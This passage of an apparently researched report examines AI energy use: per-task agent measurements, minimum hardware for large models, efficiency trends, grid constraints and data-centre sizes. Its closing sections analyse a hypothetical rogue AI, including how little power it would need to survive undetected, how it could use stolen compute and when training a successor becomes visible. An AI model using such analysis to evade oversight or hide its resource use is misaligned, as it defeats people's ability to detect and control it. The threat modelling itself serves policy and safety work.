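The result is close to Hausfather's, but both calculations rely on the same weak assumption, that reading a cached token takes a tenth of the energy of processing a new one. This ratio is based mainly on prices, since AI companies charge about a tenth as much for cached tokens. If the true ratio were 1%, the total in the table would fall to about 75 Wh, and at 25% it would rise to about 335 Wh. Usage also differs a lot from person to person. Couch's median session took only 41 Wh because it involved about 600,000 tokens, compared with around ten million for Hausfather.

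Luo and colleagues directly measured an agent's energy use. They ran Qwen3.8-27B on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, one after another on their two-card server. The average task used 2,989 kJ, or 0.83 kWh. The server drew 1,406 W on average, which works out to about 35 minutes per task.

The agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same server used when answering 16 chatbot requests per second. The agent ran alone, so there were no other requests to batch with its own. It also processed a growing amount of text and spent part of the time running commands and tests. During those pauses, the graphics cards' power draw fell from about 800 W to 150 W, but the ordinary processors kept working and the server's total power stayed fairly high. The graphics cards accounted for only 56% of the energy.

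The measurement covers one server running one fairly small model, and it leaves out data-centre cooling. It is still a better guide to an agent working alone on its own hardware than Hausfather's figures, which are for a share of Anthropic's servers. At 1.4 kW, such an agent would use 34 kWh a day, slightly more than an average American household.

Hausfather's 3 kWh a day averages 125 W, about as much as a large television uses. A 125 W supply couldn't run the same model, though, because the machine that holds the model needs far more power.

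### How much power does the smallest installation need?

In practice, a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, because reading them from slower storage takes too long. A drive that delivers 10 GB per second would need 50 seconds to read 500 GB of weights, and a model that uses all its parameters for every token would incur that delay each time. Mixture-of-experts models use fewer parameters per token, but they still need all their weights in memory because the next token may require different ones.

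Developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter, but they can round the finished weights to fewer bits, which is called quantisation. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model take up 500 GB. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of chip memory, so it can hold the weights with 140 GB left for the conversations in progress.

At the working figure of 1.5 kW per H100, this server needs about 12 kW, as much as ten average American homes. It would usually need less. At 70% of its rated 10.2 kW, it draws about 7 kW, or 8 kW with overheads.

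| Model size | Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | Eight-H100 servers needed | Power, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 16 | 2,000 GB | 4 | 48 kW |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | 2 | 24 kW |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 1 | 12 kW |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-R1) | 8 | 671 GB | 2 | 24 kW |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-R1) | 4 | 336 GB | 1 | 12 kW |

DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits is slightly too big for one server and needs only part of a second. Oviedo and colleagues modelled it on ten H100s with a maximum power draw of 12.5 kW.

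Developers of closed models rarely publish their sizes, so one trillion parameters is only an example. If a frontier model were ten times larger, its weights would take up 5,000 GB at 4 bits. Running it would take eight servers, or nine to leave memory for conversations, and about 110 kW.

Quantisation can make a model less accurate because it involves rounding. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) found that 4-bit models generally use less energy per token, but that some needed so many more tokens that they used up to 3.5 times as much energy per completed task. So using 4 bits can lower the power a model needs while making it take longer to finish a task.

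Luo and colleagues also tried limiting the power of their graphics cards directly. While working on a single maths problem, each card drew about 420 W of a possible 600 W. A limit of 400 W didn't affect the speed, since the chips were mostly waiting for memory. At 300 W, the speed fell to about a third. The model still ran, but it used 2.5 times as much energy per token as at 400 W, because the rest of the server drew power for longer to produce each token.

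### What about a desktop computer?

Smaller open-weight models run on hardware that fits under a desk. In *ProgRouter* (2026), a study of how to divide work among AI agents, the coordinating agent ran on a workstation with an RTX PRO 6000, the type of card Luo and colleagues used. Its model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, has 80 billion parameters and uses about three billion of them for each token. The weights take up 40 GB at 4 bits or 80 GB at 8 bits, so they fit in the card's 96 GB of memory. The card draws up to 600 W, so the whole computer probably needs less than 1 kW, about as much as a small electric heater.

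A laptop can run a smaller model. *AgentStop* (2026) describes a coding agent that used Qwen3-Coder-30B to work on a SWE-bench task on an Apple M1 Max laptop, whose charger supplies at most 140 W. The model has 30 billion parameters, which take up only 15 GB at 4 bits each.

Computers that serve one user can run a model from an ordinary wall socket. They usually need more energy per token than a busy data centre, because they have few requests to process together. They are also slower, and the models they can hold are less capable than the largest ones.

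A single server drawing 12 kW could run a trillion-parameter model. The cluster that trained Grok 4 drew around 150 MW, roughly 12,500 times as much. The server would take almost 3,000 years to use the 310 GWh that went into Grok 4's final training run.

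## How quickly is AI becoming more energy-efficient, and how far can this go?

AI chips do roughly 40% more computation per joule each year. From chip progress alone, a job that needs 12 kW today would need about 2.2 kW in five years. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation and improving the software that serves models to users. These gains multiply, but some only help companies with very many customers. Several of the fastest published rates are also for training models rather than running them.

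### Chips

The 40% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and it means that efficiency doubles about every two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to only 29% a year. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites 2.7 years for graphics chips working with 32-bit numbers, so the longer figure may be left over from that older measure.

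Comparing chips at the same precision gives a rough check on how quickly efficiency is improving. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second on 700 W, or 1.4×10^12 FLOP per joule. The B200 performs about 62% more per joule, and Epoch AI puts its efficiency at roughly three times that of the older A100.

| NVIDIA chip | Year | 16-bit FLOP per joule | Gain over the previous chip |
|---|---|---|---|
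| A100 | 2020 | 0.8 × 10^12 | |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.4 × 10^12 | × 1.8 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.3 × 10^12 | × 1.6 |

A threefold gain in four years is about 32% a year, which is between the two published rates. The B200 figure is uncertain, since Oviedo and colleagues cite an analysis that puts the B200's advantage over the H100 at between 47% and 82%.

Peak arithmetic figures may understate how much better chips are getting at running models. In an industry benchmark that Oviedo and colleagues cite, a B200 running Llama 3.1 405B produced 2.8–3.4 times as many tokens per second as an H100. If the B200 draws about 1,000 W, that is 2.0–2.4 times as many tokens per joule. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a similar gap across the whole market, where capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by a measure that includes memory and communication between chips, while capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew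 2.6-fold. These figures measure capacity, not energy, but they suggest that newer chips are improving most in the areas that limit agents' speed.

Part of the improvement comes from smaller transistors. The energy a transistor needs to switch falls roughly in proportion to its area. The wires between transistors have not improved in the same way. Ho and colleagues found that the capacitance of a centimetre of on-chip wire, which determines the energy needed to charge it, stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022. They think wires probably now account for most of the energy chips use in switching and signalling.

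Chips also save energy by working with shorter numbers. Long multiplication of two 16-bit numbers takes about 16 × 16 one-bit steps, and 8-bit numbers need only a quarter as many. In practice, halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Epoch AI thinks chips have already achieved most of this gain, because common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and can hardly shrink further.

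Moving data takes far more energy than calculating with it. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading a single bit from ordinary memory takes about 5. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore uses as much energy as about 500 operations on it. Designers respond by placing memory closer to the processor and reusing each number as often as possible. Some companies also build chips only for inference. Oviedo and colleagues cite gains of 5–20 times in tokens per watt for such chips, though they are less useful for other tasks.

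### The software that serves models

Google reports the largest improvement. According to Elsworth and colleagues, the energy used by the median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier, which together account for nearly all of the reduction.

The 33-fold fall in the energy used by Google's median prompt, to 0.24 Wh, is a poor guide to how fast the underlying technology improves. It implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in 2024, far more than the 0.3 Wh that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4o a few months later. Google's system may have been unusually inefficient to begin with.

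The definition of the median also matters. Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average energy per prompt for each of Google's models, rank the models by it, and report the average for the model that handles the middle prompt. Suppose a small model handles 45% of prompts and a large one handles the rest, using ten times as much energy per prompt. If Google moves another 10% of prompts to the small model, the median falls tenfold, but total energy use falls by only 15%. Google hasn't published the actual mix, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 33-fold fall came from shifts like this. The figure also doesn't account for changes in the quality of the answers.

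The individual techniques have smaller effects. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, instead of generating them one by one. Oviedo and colleagues cite speedups of 2–3 times. Disaggregated serving uses separate machines to process prompts and generate answers, because the two jobs strain different parts of a chip. It produces 1.4–2.3 times as many tokens per second. Operators can also route easy questions to a small model, which in some tests cut costs by a factor of 2–4 while keeping 97% of the quality.

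Oviedo and colleagues combined published results like these to estimate how much further the energy used per query could fall, counting only methods already in use or close to being used.

| Source of savings | Range considered | Median query, from 0.31 Wh | Cautious combination | Optimistic combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 1.5–2.5× | 0.16 Wh | 1.5× | 2× |
| Serving software | 1.5–5× | 0.11 Wh | 2× | 2.5× |
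| Models | 1.5–10× | 0.08 Wh | 2.5× | 4× |
| All together | | | about 8× | 20× |

The projection of 8–20 is lower than 125, the product of the upper ends of the individual ranges, because the methods overlap and operators have to trade some against others. It is based on separate experiments, and nobody has measured it on one system. It also assumes that the more energy-efficient models remain competitive.

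Serving software accounts for only a factor of 2–2.5 in these combinations, and a small installation would get less because routing and disaggregated serving work best with many machines and a steady stream of requests. Speculative decoding can give a single user faster answers, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips needed to hold the large model.

Better cooling can save little more electricity at the best sites. Google's data centres have an average PUE of 1.09, so eliminating all remaining overhead would cut their total electricity use by about 8%.

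### Models that need less computation

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the training computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The estimate is for 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16–60 a year from 2023 to 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper fits a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least training computation at the time.

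Estimates differ partly because they count different things. MIRI includes post-training, the later phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Post-training can add a lot of ability for little extra computation, so including it raises the estimated rate of improvement. Reasoning models also use more computation when answering questions, so counting only training computation overstates the saving.

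MIRI also measures catch-up, the computation a later developer needs to match an ability someone else has already achieved. The later developer knows which methods work and can train on the output of larger models. Newer models may also score well because their developers tuned them to popular tests or because the questions leaked into their training data, either of which would make progress look faster than it was.

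A more direct method is to find pairs of models with the same measured ability and compare their training computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method and estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. It describes the method as quite unreliable because there are few pairs. Release dates can also badly distort the estimates. If two equally capable models came out a month apart and the newer one had used a fifth of the computation, the implied annual reduction would be a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

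The rate of improvement also varies with model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a previous estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with experiments on very small models. For training runs of 10^16 FLOP, which an H100 could finish in under a minute, the gain over a decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from hardware over the same period. At the scale of 2023's large models, 72% of the measured improvement (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. Extending a smooth trend is therefore risky, because the next change of that size might come next year or not for decades.

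Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better training data, rather than better algorithms, could account for most of the efficiency gains, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. For recent models, a threefold gain per year is probably a cautious estimate, and tenfold is plausible. The upper end of MIRI's range likely includes much besides efficiency.

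### Does cheaper training mean cheaper running?

Savings in training computation carry over only partly to running the model. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Generating a token takes about 2 × N FLOP, regardless of the amount of training data. If a developer uses a threefold saving in training to shrink N and D by the same factor, each becomes about 1.7 times smaller (the square root of three). The model then needs about 1.7 times less computation per token.

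Developers also often use extra computation in training to reduce the computation needed for each later answer. They do this by training a small model on far more data than would be efficient if only training mattered.

A smaller model may also need to write more to get the same result. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning makes small models more accurate but uses so much energy that larger models can be more efficient. Oviedo and colleagues are more optimistic, pointing to reasoning models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that learned from DeepSeek-R1 and performed comparably to models three to five times their size. Another model, MiniMax-M1, needs a quarter of the computation that DeepSeek-R1 does to generate 100,000 tokens. Whether a smaller model saves energy probably depends on the task, because the saving disappears if it has to write several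 times as many tokens.

Prices give some evidence of how quickly inference is becoming more efficient. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI analysis in which the price per token for a fixed benchmark score may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. It also cites a study in which the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold a year on a harder set. Prices also depend on competition, profit margins and chip costs, so energy use could have fallen much less. Still, it would be surprising if prices had dropped this far without a large fall in the computation needed for each answer.

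### A worked example: the 12 kW server

The server that could hold a trillion-parameter model needed about 12 kW. The table shows how much power the same ability would require later if the trends continued.

| Assumption | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips double in efficiency every 2.7 years | 7.2 kW | 3.3 kW |
| Chips improve by 40% a year | 6.1 kW | 2.2 kW |
| Chips improve by 40% and computation falls 1.7-fold a year | 2.0 kW | 0.14 kW |
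| Chips improve by 40% and computation falls threefold a year | 0.7 kW | 0.009 kW |

The last row applies the full training rate to inference, which gives 12 ÷ 1.4² ÷ 3² = 0.68 kW after two years, less than many microwave ovens use. After five years, the same rates give 9 W, about as much as an LED bulb uses. Planning around that number would be absurd, because it requires a 1,300-fold improvement from trends that nobody understands well.

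The example also assumes that everything else in the installation improves as fast as the chips, including the memory that holds the weights. The gains also reach a running system in different ways. Newer chips help any model, but only if someone can obtain them. Better serving software is often free to download. A model that needs less computation is usually a different model, so an existing system would have to compress itself or train a replacement to benefit.

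### Physical limits

Erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived the limit in 1961:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9×10^-21 J. An H100 uses about 7×10^-13 J per 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times as much. Chips can't close that whole gap, because each operation involves many bits, and a transistor working at the limit would constantly make errors.

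Ho and colleagues estimated how energy-efficient conventional chips could realistically become. Reliable switching takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum, and they assumed that each 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. They then added the energy for charging the wires, which depends on their length and the square of the voltage. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and they allowed for 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

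Sampling from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7×10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Adjusted to 16-bit numbers, that is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, so the room for improvement could plausibly be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach a 200-fold gain about 16 years after the H100's release, in the late 2030s. If the whole 12 kW installation improved by the same factor, it would need about 60 W.

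The estimate covers only conventional digital chips. It excludes analogue computing, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible computing, which would recover the energy stored in each transistor instead of losing it as heat. Any of these might improve efficiency further, but none has yet replaced ordinary chips in large data centres.

The human brain runs on roughly 20 W, which proves that general intelligence is physically possible at that power, but not that a digital computer can achieve it. Brains use slow chemical signals and keep memory and processing in the same place, and estimates of how much computation they do differ by orders of magnitude. A 12 kW server uses as much power as 600 brains, but if it is writing answers for 60 people at once, it uses about 200 W per person, or ten times as much as a brain. The brain's efficiency is a reason not to treat AI's current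 power needs as a floor, but it is little help in predicting when they might fall that far.

### Why total demand keeps rising

Companies are adding computing capacity faster than chips are becoming more efficient. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. After accounting for the 1.4-fold annual gain in efficiency, the power needed for newly sold chips is growing about 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI also notes that computation per dollar and computation per watt have improved at about the same rate, so each dollar spent on chips still adds about the same power demand, and power use grows as spending grows.

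Cheaper computation also encourages people to use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that if one in ten of a billion daily chatbot queries became a long reasoning query, daily electricity use would rise from about 0.7 to 1.7 GWh. Fairly conservative efficiency gains would bring it back down to 0.8 GWh, so this modest change in use would cancel the entire improvement.

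They add that past forecasts of runaway demand have often been wrong. A 1999 forecast predicted that the internet would use half of the American grid's electricity by 2010, but data centres peaked at around 2%. However, AI's growth is already raising data centres' power use, and Ostrovsky judges that larger models and growing demand currently outweigh the efficiency gains.

The power used at the frontier can therefore grow while the power needed for any fixed ability falls. This is clearest for training, because the threefold rate applies to it directly. If chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year and the computation needed fell threefold, matching the result of a 150 MW training run like Grok 4's in the same number of days would take 4.2 times less power each year. It would take about 36 MW after one year, 9 MW after two and 2 MW after three. Meanwhile, the power used by the largest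 runs has been growing 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* also predicts that smaller, cheaper models will quickly match today's frontier, even if demand for computing outstrips supply.

The power needed to run an AI of a given ability falls every year after someone first builds one. If rogue AI becomes dangerous at a certain level of ability, a rule covering only sites above 100 MW would apply to the first developers to reach that level but miss many of those who followed. That level of ability may also become less dangerous as companies and governments use stronger models to find security flaws and defend their networks. But that depends on how well they prepare, while power needs will probably keep falling regardless.

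## Is a shortage of electricity slowing AI down?

Electricity shortages delay data centres and make them more expensive, but AI computing capacity still grew very quickly in 2025 and 2026. Hardly anyone disputes that new sites can wait years for a grid connection, but people disagree about how much a developer with plenty of money can do about it.

### How much power does AI use in total?

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW of facility power if they all ran at full load at once. For comparison, peak electricity demand in the Netherlands is 19 GW.

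Some of these chips were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. The range depends on whether a chip starts operating three months or six months after it is sold. Reducing the 30 GW in proportion gives 18–24 GW. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the chips not yet running were the newest and most efficient.

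Epoch AI expects the world's AI computing capacity to grow roughly two- to threefold in 2026. If chips become 40% more efficient, the 30 GW would grow to between 43 and 64 GW by the end of the year. This is an extrapolation, and sales could easily put the total outside that range.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes figures for all data centres, including those that do no AI work. Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports a 17% increase from 2024, so the 2024 figure was about 415 TWh.

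Gigawatts of capacity can't be compared directly with terawatt-hours of yearly use. Capacity is the most power the equipment could draw at one moment, while yearly use also depends on how many hours it runs and how much power it draws while running. If 30 GW of AI chips ran at full power for a whole year, they would use 263 TWh, more than half of what all data centres used in 2025. AI's actual share must have been a good deal smaller, because much of the 30 GW was added during the year and working chips rarely draw their maximum.

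The world's data centres use 485 TWh a year, an average of 55 GW. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the IEA puts their capacity at 120 GW, so they seem to use about half of it on average. The capacity figure is a year newer than the consumption figure, which slightly exaggerates the gap. Utilities have to plan for peak demand, so a site that uses half its capacity over the year can be as hard to connect as one that uses all of it.

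### The largest sites

Since mid-2024, the record for IT power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months, or grown by a factor of 2.3 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. The second factor is 1.4 times the first, which matches the yearly gain in chip efficiency.

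Colossus 2, xAI's second data centre in the Memphis area, was the largest AI data centre by power until October 2026, when the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, overtook it. The table multiplies the IT power in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI's default factors for cooling and losses, which are 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

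| Site | IT power, November 2026 | Facility power, by default factor | IT power when complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 1,240 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | 946 MW | 1,320 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 MW | 990–1,150 MW | 824 MW |

New Carlisle's facility power is about what a million average American households use. The order of the top two sites, New Carlisle and Colossus 2, is uncertain. Epoch AI says its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and the default factors put Colossus 2 ahead on facility power.

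More power also doesn't always mean more computation. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, Abilene has the computing capacity of about 1,019,000 H100s and New Carlisle has that of 818,000, although Abilene uses a fifth less power. Much of the difference comes from the chips, as Abilene has newer NVIDIA models and New Carlisle has Amazon's own.

The largest sites hold less of the world's AI computing capacity than their size suggests. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with about 44% of that capacity. The rest is in smaller or harder-to-find sites.

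### The case that power is the bottleneck

Before a grid operator connects a large new site, it has to study how the site would change the flow of power and whether the network needs upgrades. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* blames the shortage on a backlog of these studies rather than a lack of energy. The median wait to connect an American power plant has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. Data centres in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market for them, can wait up to seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and large consumers are waiting for connections, according to an IEA count cited in Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026).

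Planning rules make the waits longer. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* explains that planners assume every large customer will draw full power at the same time, and then require new lines and substations to meet a total peak that rarely occurs. If a site has its own generators and batteries, planners treat them as adding to the burden on the grid instead of reducing it.

A developer that builds its own power plant instead of waiting for a grid connection must still wait for equipment. *The IEA Weighs in*, by currentclimatedp, gives the IEA's lead times as about five years for gas turbines and two to three years for transformers. An investor quoted in Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* says a gas plant now costs over $3,000 per kW, up from about $1,000 a decade ago.

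Utilities have also begun to limit power to sites that are already connected. Earlier in 2026 the Mississippi utility Entergy told Amazon that it would have to start taking the company's data centres off the grid at peak times, according to The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* reports that the US Department of Energy used emergency powers in early 2026 to move data centres onto backup generators when demand was high. PJM, the largest American grid operator, holds auctions to secure enough power plants for future years, and in the summer of 2026 it fell 6.8 GW short of its reliability target.

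The insurance broker Howden reports that American data centres' demand for power has grown by 19% a year since 2000, while the grid has grown by 2%. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* misreports this comparison of growth rates as a claim that data centres demand ten times as much power as is available. Data centres' share of the grid rose from 0.1% to 5% over the same period. Demand that starts so small can grow much faster than the grid for decades without causing a shortage, although it can't do so forever.

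### The case that it is not

Epoch AI has argued since December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky's main reason is that electricity is cheap compared with chips, as it was for Grok 4.

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the Abilene data center at $31.2 billion. A gas plant large enough for the whole site would cost between $3.0 and $3.5 billion at $3,000 per kW. A decade ago it would have cost a third as much, so the price rise adds roughly 7% to the cost of the project. No developer would abandon a site like this over that increase, particularly if the alternative is to leave the chips idle.

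Paying more can also save time. Ostrovsky's example is xAI, which brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days by quickly installing gas turbines. CSIS cites xAI as evidence for the opposite view, because the wait for the grid was so long that the company rented portable generators at a far higher cost per unit of electricity. Both descriptions are accurate, since power was scarce in Memphis and xAI paid to avoid the wait. The turbines also affected xAI's neighbours, as they reportedly lacked pollution controls and nitrogen dioxide levels nearby rose sharply.

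Many others want to do the same. By the IEA's count, developers have proposed 70 GW of on-site generation at data centres, almost all of it in the United States, but only 5.6 GW is under construction. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the largest proposals are campuses of several gigawatts that intend to run entirely off the grid, so a grid power cut would not affect them. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* notes that these sites also need large batteries, because an AI data centre's demand swings quickly and widely and gas plants struggle to follow it.

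Flexible use could provide more power than on-site plants. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid would have 76 GW to spare if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% by using less at times of peak demand. That is equivalent to switching off for about 22 hours a year. Grids have to be large enough for a few very hot or cold days, so they have spare capacity for the rest of the year. Ostrovsky admits that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

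### What developers built in 2026

Half of the 12 GW of data-centre capacity planned in the United States for 2026 had been delayed or cancelled by May, according to Allianz. This figure may overstate the shortage, because plans are a poor measure of what developers would have built with unlimited power. TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'* reports that American developers have asked for 1,066 GW of grid connections, equal to 83% of the country's large-scale generating capacity. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to only about 28% of this. Many developers file the same project with several utilities, and some applicants are speculators without a customer. When the large utility Exelon began asking for financial commitments, the demand it considered highly probable fell from 18 to about 11 GW.

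Real projects have also failed for lack of power. According to The Week's *Data centers*, Oracle issued a force majeure notice, a legal step for events outside a company's control, after regulators in New Mexico blocked the gas pipeline for its Project Jupiter. Other delays have little to do with electricity. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) points to local opposition and shortages of skilled workers, and the IEA expects shortages of memory and advanced chip packaging to last for years. If chips are scarce too, more electricity would not speed AI up by much.

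Despite all this, construction was fast. The 93 purpose-built AI sites that the IEA tracks reached 17 GW in September 2026, up from under 2 GW two years earlier. Abilene had 0.3 GW in operation in April and about 0.8 GW in November.

If power were the tightest limit everywhere, chips should be piling up in storage. CSIS says this is happening, and that the big cloud companies can't power the chips they already own. But CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported that the time from delivery to paid use fell from about three months in May 2025 to "within weeks" by the end of the year. This is only one company's experience, but it suggests that idle chips were not a universal problem.

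The limits may tighten later. If the power capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach almost 4 GW by the second quarter of 2028. The largest site in Epoch AI's database for that date is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2.3 GW. The database includes only sites where construction has begun, and the fastest projects take less than two years, so someone could still start a larger one in time. If no one does, growth at single sites will slow, and the largest training runs will have to spread across several sites sooner.

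So far, limits on electricity supply seem to have affected where and when companies build data centers more than whether they build them. They have probably also reduced the total built, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### Does scarcity hold back everyone equally?

A lawful developer with money can cope with a power shortage by moving to a region with a shorter queue for grid connections, putting up collateral for a connection, or ordering its own turbines, as Anthropic is doing with a $3.4 billion investment in on-site generation. It can also rent a site that already has power. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year. The shortage raises such a company's costs and delays it by some months.

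A rogue AI without funds or a legal identity could not use any of these options unless people helped it. It could not sign a contract with a utility or get a permit for a gas plant, so building a site of hundreds of megawatts would be far harder for it than for Anthropic.

But the seven-year wait in Northern Virginia is for very large new connections. The 12 kW server that could hold a trillion-parameter model needs no grid study, because many ordinary buildings already have enough power for it. The queue also doesn't affect the many gigawatts of AI chips already running. A rogue AI that gained access to some of them would use electricity that somebody else had already arranged and was paying for. Competition for computing power might make that access more expensive to rent (the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026), but it would not prevent the AI from stealing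 it.

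## How much power would a rogue AI need, and would the demand be visible?

A rogue AI could run on a single server that draws about 12 kW, which many buildings could supply without anyone noticing. Training a successor as large as Grok 4 would take around 150 MW for months, and a new site for that training run would appear in planning records and satellite images long before it was finished. In the wide range between these sizes, the AI could do a great deal and outsiders would struggle to pick out its electricity use.

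### Power needed at three scales

The table uses the working figure of 1.5 kW per H100. The last column compares each scale with the 30 GW that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need at full load.

| Scale | Power | What the system could do | Similar electricity use | Share of world AI capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H100s | 12 kW | Run one copy of a trillion-parameter model | 10 average American homes | 0.00004% |
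| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 15 MW | Run about 1,250 such copies, or do 7% of Grok 4's training computation in 100 days | 12,500 homes, or a large industrial plant | 0.05% |
| A frontier training run, 100,000 H100-equivalents or more | 150 MW or more | Train a model like Grok 4 in about five months | 125,000 homes | 0.5% or more |

One copy of a model can do several jobs at once. A busy eight-H100 server can write almost 60 answers at the same time, each at about 30 words per second, so 1,250 servers could write around 70,000. Agents with long histories use more chip memory, so fewer fit on a server. A 15 MW supply could therefore support between 1,250 agents, at one per server, and around 70,000.

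Fifteen megawatts is also enough to train a useful model. EPRI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3 was only about 3 MW.

Sites big enough for the last row already exist. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of IT power, or roughly 280 MW with cooling and losses. At 40% utilisation, it could perform the computation used to train Grok 4 in about ten weeks. The 150 MW figure is for a frontier training run in 2025, and the largest runs of 2026 probably need two or three times as much power.

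### Survival, operation and self-improvement

The table suggests that power barely limits a rogue AI's survival, limits large-scale operation somewhat, and strongly limits the training of a successor.

The claim about survival is well supported. Even a model ten times larger would need only about 110 kW, and the United States has millions of commercial customers in this range, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI treaties. At 8 to 20 cents per kWh, electricity for a 12 kW server costs between $8,000 and $21,000 a year. The system would still need suitable chips and somewhere to run them, which may be much harder to get than the power.

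Whether power would limit large-scale operation is less clear. The world has about 2,000 times as much AI capacity as the 15 MW in the table, so there is no physical shortage, but a rogue AI would have difficulty getting access to it. A new 15 MW connection needs the cooperation of a utility, and the electricity would cost $11 million to $26 million a year. Using an existing site requires access to somebody else's chips. Nobody knows how many copies a rogue AI would need to do serious harm. If a few servers are enough, power doesn't limit operation much more than it limits survival.

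Training a successor is where power matters most, since a run of Grok 4's size would take four years on 15 MW.

Efficiency gains weaken this limit over time. At recent rates of improvement, training a model as capable as Grok 4 in the same number of days would take about 9 MW two years after Grok 4's release. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that the same gains help whoever has the most computing power. A rogue AI with 9 MW could therefore match a two-year-old frontier model while falling further behind the newest ones.

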